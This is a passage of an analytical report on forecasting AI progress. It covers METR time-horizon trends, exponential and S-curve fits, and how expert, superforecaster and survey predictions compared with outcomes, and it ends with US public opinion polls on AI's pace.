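|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| 12 months | 11 hours | 50 hours |
| 24 months | 17 hours | 463 hours |

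METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview four months after the release of Opus 4.5 and reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The straight-line projection falls below the interval and the doubling projection falls inside it.

However, the projection depends heavily on which two points are chosen. If it starts from GPT-5, at 214 minutes in the same table, constant doubling gives only about 8.4 hours. A correction METR made in March 2026 could also change the projection, because it lowered recent values by up to 20%. If it took the full 20% off Opus 4.5 and nothing off Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the straight line would give 5.7 hours and constant doubling 8.1 hours. The Mythos result is therefore good evidence against a straight line but weak evidence for any particular doubling time.

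### Schrittwieser's essay

Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, published an essay in September 2025 called *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* reports that he compared talk of an AI bubble to early reactions to COVID-19, when politicians and commentators dismissed a pandemic that the trend already made obvious. He thought people were making a similar mistake when they saw current AI systems fail at a task and concluded that AI would never do it well.

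Schrittwieser extended the trends in METR's series and in GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that compares models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. He predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for an eight-hour day by mid-2026, and that at least one would match human experts across many industries before the end of that year.

The first prediction came true at METR's 50% success rate, with estimated time horizons of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Mythos Preview. It did not come true at the stricter 80% success rate, where Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview at 4 hours. Schrittwieser's employer sells AI, which is a reason to check his selection of evidence, though METR's measurements don't depend on him.

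His analogy is also limited, because an epidemic grows exponentially only at first, then slows as people change their behaviour or the virus runs out of people to infect. Someone who extended the March 2020 curve far enough would have predicted more infections than there are people.

### Why early data fit both curves

Gary Marcus calls the assumption that doubling will continue indefinitely the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby may double its weight in four months, but it won't keep doubling until it leaves for college. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus lists possible limits for AI, including shortages of energy and chips, and developers building systems to do well on the tests. He is right that exponential growth rarely lasts. But people know when a baby's growth will slow because they have watched many others grow up. They have no comparable record of completed AI trends,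 so the analogy doesn't show when AI progress will slow.

The alternative that forecasters usually consider is an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially, passes an *inflection point* where its growth is steepest, and levels off at a ceiling $K$:

$$h(t)=\frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

Here $r$ is the early growth rate and $t_0$ is the date of the inflection point. Long before that date, the curve is almost identical to the exponential $x(t)=Ke^{r(t-t_0)}$. The ratio between them is

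$$\frac{h(t)}{x(t)}=\frac{1}{1+e^{r(t-t_0)}}=1-\frac{h(t)}{K}$$

So a quantity that has reached 5% of its ceiling is only 5% below the exponential.

| Position, in early doubling times | S-curve compared with exponential |
|---|---|
| 4 before the inflection point | 6% lower |
| 2 before | 20% lower |
| At the inflection point | 50% lower |
| 2 after | 80% lower |

If the doubling time is four months, an S-curve is only 20% below the exponential eight months before its inflection point. METR's March correction changed some values by that much. Even at the inflection point, the two curves differ only by a factor of two, while METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". He also notes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be a statistical artefact.

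The ceiling is even harder to estimate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that if only the early part of an S-curve is available, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. METR prefers an exponential because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. An exponential is a reasonable description of the past, but by the arithmetic above, an S-curve could also have shown no visible slowdown.

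### The case for an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data on 15 leading models, the most recent from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. They concluded that AI capabilities might soon level off.

Ge and colleagues' S-curve matched the data much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 instead of 340. But the comparison favours the S-curve, because it was fitted to minimise errors in minutes, while METR's curve minimises errors in the logarithm of the time horizon. If a model's true horizon is half a minute, an estimate ten times too high is off by only 4.5 minutes, so a fit in minutes depends mostly on the few most recent models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested the curves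 only on the data used to fit them.

To explain a slowdown, they also propose a second model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the abilities of the underlying language model and one for the gains from reasoning. The second curve rises steeply as the first levels off, so their product can look exponential for longer than either curve alone. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves levels off after the last inflection point unless a new breakthrough adds another curve. When they fit the model to METR's data, the inflection point falls in November 2024 for the underlying language models and in June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026.

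Later results count against the single S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so an inflection in mid-2025, when the best models had time horizons of about two hours on METR's original tasks, implies a ceiling of about four hours. METR's newer tasks raise GPT-5's time horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes in the January table. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts it at about six hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 begins just below six hours, so that result alone doesn't rule out the ceiling, but the interval for Mythos Preview begins at 8.5 hours.

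The two-part model is harder to reject, because it predicted rapid growth until mid-2026. So far there is little sign of the levelling-off it predicts. Epoch's capabilities index rose from 162.5 in June to 174 in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's internal models' scores on the company's version of that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. However, Ge and colleagues fitted a different series, and a few months is too short a period to test for a plateau.

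The two-part model can be made to fit almost any result, because if growth continues, a supporter can say, perhaps correctly, that a new breakthrough has added a third S-curve. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. Progress since 2024 has been fast partly because developers rapidly expanded reinforcement learning from a small base. Once it takes up a sizeable share of their computing budgets, they can no longer expand it so quickly, and the post predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Researchers can check this against company spending as well as model scores.

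### What the time horizon can and can't measure

METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used for Mythos Preview. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 could already solve some of the hardest ones. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January set and relied on estimates for the others.

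Equal increases in time horizon may also represent unequal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. An increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The rapid rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 may partly reflect this easy stretch, and later gains of the same size may represent more progress.

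A 50% time horizon also isn't the length of task that someone can safely delegate. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who doesn't know which kind of task they have must check the work.

METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and they usually take longer than someone who knows it well. Its tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so unrealistic, and the sample of people so small and biased, that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. METR itself finds that agents do worse on messier tasks. That weakens predictions about jobs, but it doesn't account for the improvement on the tasks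 METR uses.

Records from inside AI companies show how far projections can exceed AI's performance on real work. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Projections of METR's series from Epoch-style scores give task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those projections imply.

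Yet success on real tasks has also risen quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. OpenAI measured its own systems, and the rates vary by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code.

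METR has begun to address these limits. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone could therefore project the curve for checkable tasks correctly and still overestimate AI on other work.

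### Projecting without knowing the curve

The existence of exponential growth bias doesn't mean that any given curve will continue. Wagenaar and Sagaria could call their participants' answers wrong because the researchers had built the series to be exponential. But a low forecast of AI progress could come from either the bias or a considered belief that growth will slow.

An observer can still calculate what each assumption implies. If the time horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, a four-month doubling time gives 128 hours a year later and a seven-month doubling time gives about 52. A straight line at the earlier pace gives about 22 hours, and an S-curve near its ceiling might give less. With an interval as wide as the one for Mythos Preview, a single result of 50 hours couldn't rule out most of these possibilities. Results from several models, measured on tasks long enough for the models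 to fail, would distinguish the possibilities much better.

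## How expert forecasts compared with what happened

Since 2021, researchers have run several contests and surveys in which people made numerical forecasts of AI progress months or years ahead. Many of the forecast dates have now passed. Forecasts of AI test scores were mostly too low, although some groups did well. Several famous predictions about AI's practical effects were much too optimistic.

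Forecasting contests usually ask for probabilities across a range of outcomes, because a single best guess doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. Suppose two people expect a score of 13% and the result is 50%. The one who thought a score of 50% was reasonably possible made a smaller mistake than the one who practically ruled it out. A forecaster is *well calibrated* if the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.

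### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, with a prize pool of $5,000 for each benchmark. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested video recognition and recognition of images altered to fool the system.

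When the contest began, the best MATH score was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3% (Steinhardt, *AI forecasting one year in*, 2022). On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was 68%. They had given very little probability to scores that high on either test. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected on video, but somewhat slower on altered images.

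Steinhardt was surprised at how bold the MATH forecasts were, because they implied a score above 50% by 2025. AI passed 50% about three years earlier than that.

How accurate a forecaster looks can depend heavily on the date of the check. The record MATH score came from Minerva, a language model whose developers happened to publish it on the day the forecasts fell due. A day earlier, the best score was still about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high.

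Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range the forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought this might explain the MMLU miss. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would have exceeded his 95th percentile (the score he thought only 5% likely to be beaten) even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. The 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

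The next round of forecasts was more accurate. Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022 and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below his median, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, slightly above it. The crowd forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was slightly more accurate than his. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt had published his reasoning in advance, so he could check that too. He had named most of the sources of improvement but had forgotten that developers would train new models on more data as well as making them larger.

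Later accounts can omit this difference between the two years. According to a 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the contests of 2021 to 2023 showed that AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress. That fits Hypermind's forecasters in the first year, but not Metaculus or Steinhardt in the second.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a much larger contest between June and October 2022. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives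 the probability each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One surprise doesn't prove that a forecast was bad, but it is evidence in favour of the forecaster who gave it the higher probability. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did, so it favours the experts by a factor of 3.7. If all four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply that they occur together about once in 32,000 cases, and the experts' probabilities about once in 500. But the outcomes weren't independent, because better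 language models made all of them more likely. The results in the table are therefore closer to one or two large surprises than to four separate ones.

The experts may have done better than the superforecasters partly because they already knew that Minerva had scored 50% on MATH. Steinhardt found that the superforecasters' first MATH forecasts for 2024 had a 95th percentile of only 55%, apparently because they hadn't taken Minerva's score into account. They raised their forecasts in the final round, but Steinhardt still ranked them below the experts. The 2024 results weren't in yet when he made the comparison, so he used Metaculus's newer forecasts in place of the outcome.

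The ranking surprised Steinhardt, because AI researchers had seemed even more pessimistic than the forecasters when he spoke to them informally. At least one person had called MATH a pointless dataset because it was so far beyond what AI could do. Steinhardt now thinks experts judge better when they write down a number with some money at stake. He adds that experts who volunteer for a tournament may also be better forecasters than other experts.

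The participants overestimated progress in some technologies other than AI. For the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the experts' median forecast was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, by a factor of at least 30. So a general reluctance to predict change can't explain why they underestimated AI.

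Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the average participant didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the average participant, but still didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, had noted that political experts did worse than crude extrapolation, and suggested that AI experts could do better by using regular trends.

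Most of the 38 questions weren't about AI. Many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both rules. Extrapolation could also have missed the largest AI surprise. The best MATH score was about 7% in August 2021 and still about 7% just before Minerva, so extending that trend would not have predicted Minerva's 50%.

The institute wanted to learn whose views about the distant future deserve more trust, but it found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Accurately forecasting next year's benchmark results is therefore weak evidence that a person is right about whether AI will be dangerous.

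### A monthly panel

In FRI's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the same people answer new forecasting questions every month for three years. Most of the questions have a clear resolution date. The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

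In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed, a level the median expert had expected to take five years.

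However, the benchmark is very small. A reader pointed out in a comment on FRI's post that the section had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The 95% interval for its underlying success rate therefore runs from about 15% to 58%. Even the low end is slightly above the forecast of 14%, so the forecast was probably too low, but this result doesn't show by how much. The same reader noted that earlier models had already solved three of the problems between them, though none had solved more than one, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no AI had solved before.

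In April and May 2026 the panel forecast what METR's time horizon at 80% success would be at the end of that year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. FRI reports in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The question resolves at the end of December, so the forecasts haven't yet been proved wrong. But the panel had allowed more than eight months for the rise, and most of it had happened by 8 May.

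The size of the forecasts suggests how the panel arrived at them. There were 8.4 months left in the year, and with a doubling time of seven months, METR's long-run estimate, the time horizon would reach

$$1.5\times 2^{8.4/7}\approx 3.4\text{ hours}$$

If the time horizon doubled every four months, which is close to METR's estimate for the period since 2023, it would reach 6.4 hours. The panelists may not have calculated their answers this way, but the answers match the older, slower trend. The answers would therefore have been too low even if no panelist had exponential growth bias.

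### The argument over LEAP's scenarios

One LEAP question that drew a lot of attention described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. FRI first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Yarrow Bouchard objected that even the survey's slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents had no option for less progress than that, which may have biased their answers towards faster progress. Bouchard put the chance of AI having all the slow scenario's abilities by the end of 2030 at well below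 1 in 1,000.

A co-author of the LEAP report replied that respondents only had to choose the scenario that best matched reality, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some people had told the researchers the opposite, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. The co-author accepted that FRI should have mentioned the "best matching" wording when it presented the results.

Another problem was that the question asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was. Bouchard compared this to an election, where predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

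titotal, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, worked out how far apart the answers could be. Let $p$ be the chance a person gives to rapid progress, $a$ the share of panelists they expect to say "rapid" if it happens, and $b$ the share they expect to say so if it doesn't. The expected share is

$$s=pa+(1-p)b$$

With the values from one of titotal's examples, $p=23\%$, $a=90\%$ and $b=20\%$, the best answer is 36%, even though the person thinks rapid progress is only 23% likely. Many combinations of beliefs also give the same answer, so the answer alone doesn't show how likely the person thinks rapid progress is. One superforecaster on the panel admitted he had misread the question, and others probably did too.

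FRI corrected the wording of its report but defended the question, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes to score the forecasts. It also argued that the panel's collective judgement is more reliable than one person's, and that the report's main findings were supported by several other pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that this was one question out of 18, but suggested asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions to score.

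The slow scenario assumed that AI would rarely find new solutions to difficult problems. That part is now out of date, since AI has solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The dispute isn't settled, because the scenario also depends on robots and other abilities. A single label such as "slow" is hard to apply to a field that advances unevenly.

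### Forecasters who expected fast progress

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, began a survey of AI forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 respondents, most of whom had found the survey through the site's newsletter and posts on X. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The group therefore expected unusually fast progress, and most also saw a serious risk of disaster.

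| Question about the end of 2025 | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
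| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than those in the earlier contests. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Some caution is still due because the people who run OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July, so the test at the end of the year wasn't the one the respondents had seen.

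Respondents also benefited from the announcement of o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score to about 24% just as the survey began. Epoch AI finds that the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it, a shift of around 40 points from one new result. Good forecasts made after such an announcement don't show that the same people could have predicted it.

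People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. The second group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. People can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what those scores mean for the economy, so the survey can't show which group's long-term view is right.

The largest error was in the revenue forecasts. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure, since OpenAI's share of it dated from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would grow two- or threefold, but tripling the corrected figure would have given only $19.2 billion, and actual revenue grew nearly fivefold. Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing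 the result. Only 58% of the intervals for revenue contained it, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, so respondents were much too confident about revenue and slightly underconfident about the benchmark scores.

OpenAI rates how dangerous its models are in several areas, and the survey also asked how likely each rating was to rise during 2025. Respondents gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously, and both ratings rose. The rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks also rose, though respondents had given that only a 30% chance. Many had argued that models would struggle to develop truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also reach the higher level by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and respondents wrongly expected models to fall short of that too. A fourth question,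 about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI stopped rating that risk, which is a weakness of scoring forecasts against categories that a company can change.

### Todd's comparison and *AI 2027*

Todd, who writes about AI and had published his own forecasts, compared several groups' predictions with about 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He ranks superforecasters among the worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders said would happen in six months has taken six to 18 months.

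Todd, a LEAP panelist, predicted in August 2025 that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but the score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025 and was 94% by September 2026. He did better on METR's 80% time horizon, predicting six hours by the end of 2026, which is about what a four-month doubling time implies.

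He gives two reasons for his early mistakes. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. On the curve that scores usually follow, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so a small gain on a hard test can mean a large one is close.

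AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them. Todd treats it as probably correct, although checking it could take years. He had given only a 7% chance of something like this by the end of 2027. If the proof fails, the hundreds of smaller results would still suggest that the researchers underestimated the pace of progress, but it would be too early to judge their forecast for a famous problem.

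By contrast, *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than has occurred. It describes AI taking over AI research and then improving very quickly. The project has since compared events with the scenario and, according to Todd, found that they were moving at 70–90% of the predicted pace. At that rate, changes that the scenario spreads over 18 months would take about 20 to 26 months. Some delay was to be expected, because the scenario followed what the project thought was the single most likely course of events, which was faster than its median forecast.

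This scenario was too fast overall, but it underestimated revenue. In it, the largest AI company earns revenue at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual rate at around $65 billion.

Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he has reasons to read the record this way. He also chose which forecasts to compare, and some of his own forecasts weren't formal predictions. But he reports his own misses, and most of the numbers come from LEAP or from benchmarks that other people run.

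### Optimistic predictions that failed

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that collects prominent public predictions, shows a very different record. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 entries and marked four of those five as failures. The exception was a prediction by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had thought very unlikely.

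In the best-known failed forecast, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage.

Hinton made a prediction about AI's ability and drew a conclusion about jobs. Staff numbers mainly test the conclusion, because a program could match radiologists at reading certain scans while hospitals still needed people for the rest of the work, or while demand for scans grew. The Ledger counts the prediction as wrong because AI didn't displace radiologists. That is a reasonable judgement of his advice to students, but it doesn't measure how well the software reads a scan.

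The other three failed predictions had a 2025 deadline. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had predicted that AI would write 90% of code. Sam Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce, and Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human. These predictions are harder to judge than a forecast of a benchmark score. "90% of code" could refer to one company or the whole world, and a few agents doing paid work might count as joining the workforce.

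The Ledger is also a weak source. It has no named author, uses AI models to check its verdicts, and deliberately selects the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. Its result of one success in five is therefore little evidence of how often AI company leaders are right in general.

### Do experts and company leaders err in opposite directions?

These results suggest that experts underestimate what AI will score on tests and company leaders overestimate what it will do in the world. The first claim is well supported. Hypermind's forecasters, both groups in the 2022 tournament and the LEAP panel all underestimated scores on language-model benchmarks. The exceptions were Metaculus and Steinhardt in 2023 and the AI Digest respondents, who were close to the results on average. They forecast only about a year ahead, soon after a jump in scores had shown how fast progress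 could be.

It is much less certain that company leaders' forecasts tend to be too early. Todd and the Ledger both report this, but Todd thinks the forecasts are only slightly early, and the Ledger has very few cases. Company leaders have also predicted human-level or superhuman AI by dates between 2026 and 2029, and most of those forecasts can't be scored yet.

Forecasts of AI's practical effects were also mixed. Revenue grew faster than both AI Digest respondents and LEAP superforecasters expected. Todd reports that the superforecasters predicted combined revenue of $90 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual share was 5.7%. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. AI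 Digest respondents overestimated public concern about technology.

Hinton's mistake doesn't fit the pattern, because he was a leading scientist when he made it. The kind of question may matter more than who answers it. A company can raise its revenue as soon as customers start paying, and developers can raise a benchmark score without anyone else changing how they work. Replacing radiologists also requires hospitals, regulators and patients to change, and someone who looks mainly at the software can forget how long that takes. This explanation fits the cases, but there are too few of them to test it.

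A proper test would ask experts and company leaders the same questions, about both scores and practical effects, with the same deadlines. LEAP comes closest, since it includes people from industry and covers both kinds of question, but the deadlines for most of its forecasts haven't passed. Comparing experts' tournament answers with executives' interview remarks can't separate differences between the two groups from differences in what they were talking about. Steinhardt's experience suggests that the setting matters too, because AI researchers who seemed far too pessimistic in casual conversation did fairly well when they had to write down probabilities.

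### How the choice of questions biases the record

Many of the LEAP forecasts that look wrong were for the end of 2026, but people scored them months earlier. This makes forecasters look more pessimistic about AI progress than they are. The best score on a fixed benchmark can rise but not fall, so only forecasts that are too low can be proved wrong before the deadline. Even if half the forecasts were too low and half too high, an early check would find errors only among the low ones. Part of Todd's comparison has this bias, although the bias can't explain forecasts that were wrong by years, such as his own for FrontierMath.

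The 2022 tournament's question about when an AI would reach the Olympiad gold standard has the same problem, since FRI could score it in 2025 only because an AI had done so. The tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does so next year, it will count against the superforecasters immediately, but any credit for their lower forecast has to wait until 2030.

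Another bias arises because tournament questions need precise terms, a deadline and an answer that anyone can check. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) argues that such clear-cut questions don't represent the messiness of real situations. In AI, the checkable tasks that suit reinforcement learning are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks and forecasting questions. If progress is slower on work that requires judgement, a record made up mostly of benchmarks will exaggerate how far forecasters have underestimated AI in general.

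Benchmark creators choose tests that current systems fail, because an easy test wouldn't be useful for long, so scores start low and have far more room to rise than to fall. People also tend to remember the most dramatic questions. Steinhardt's contest had four benchmarks, but later posts and reviews mostly discuss MATH and MMLU, and few mention the image test, on which progress was slower than expected.

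Even precise questions can be ambiguous. In August 2023 researchers reported a MATH score of 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run its own computer code. One commenter on Steinhardt's post insisted that the score shouldn't count, because the original competitions ban calculators and a program can try a thousand possible answers. Others replied that Metaculus's question contained no such rule. If they were right, a forecaster who had assumed the rule could lose points because of the question's wording, even after correctly predicting how well models would do without running code.

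Broader predictions are harder still. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she recalls deciding that this forecast had failed when AI began to prove many obscure theorems, but she found the outcome more ambiguous when she went back to score it. She had underestimated time horizons earlier in the year, which may have made her too ready to believe she had missed again.

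Nobody can check a forecast of AGI before its date, so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, to learn which kinds of forecaster do best and how much weight to give their longer forecasts. But the 2022 tournament found no link between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. Short-term scores can therefore identify people who follow the field closely without showing whether their long-term forecasts are right.

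## What the public expects and how its views change

Polling companies regularly ask people three different things about AI: whether they think it is moving fast, what they expect it to do by a certain date, and whether they like it. The same person can think AI is advancing too fast, expect fairly little of it by 2030, and dislike it.

### What "too fast" measures

In a poll for The Economist in May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI development was moving too fast. Majorities also thought so in a Fox News poll in January (RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026), and a second YouGov poll about three weeks after the first (YouGov, 2026).

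| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |

The share answering "too fast" in YouGov's polls fell by six points in three weeks, but opinion probably hadn't softened. In the later poll, about 12% gave none of the three answers, presumably because they could say they weren't sure. Among those who chose one, 74% said "too fast".

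People who say AI is moving "too fast" are comparing its pace with the pace they would prefer. Someone who thinks AI is improving slowly could still find it too fast for schools or regulators to keep up with. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked about expectations instead, and 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. This suggests that many people have noticed progress, but their answers depend on what they had expected, which the question didn't measure. Neither kind of question shows how much progress people think there has been, or how much more they expect.

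### Expectations with a date attached

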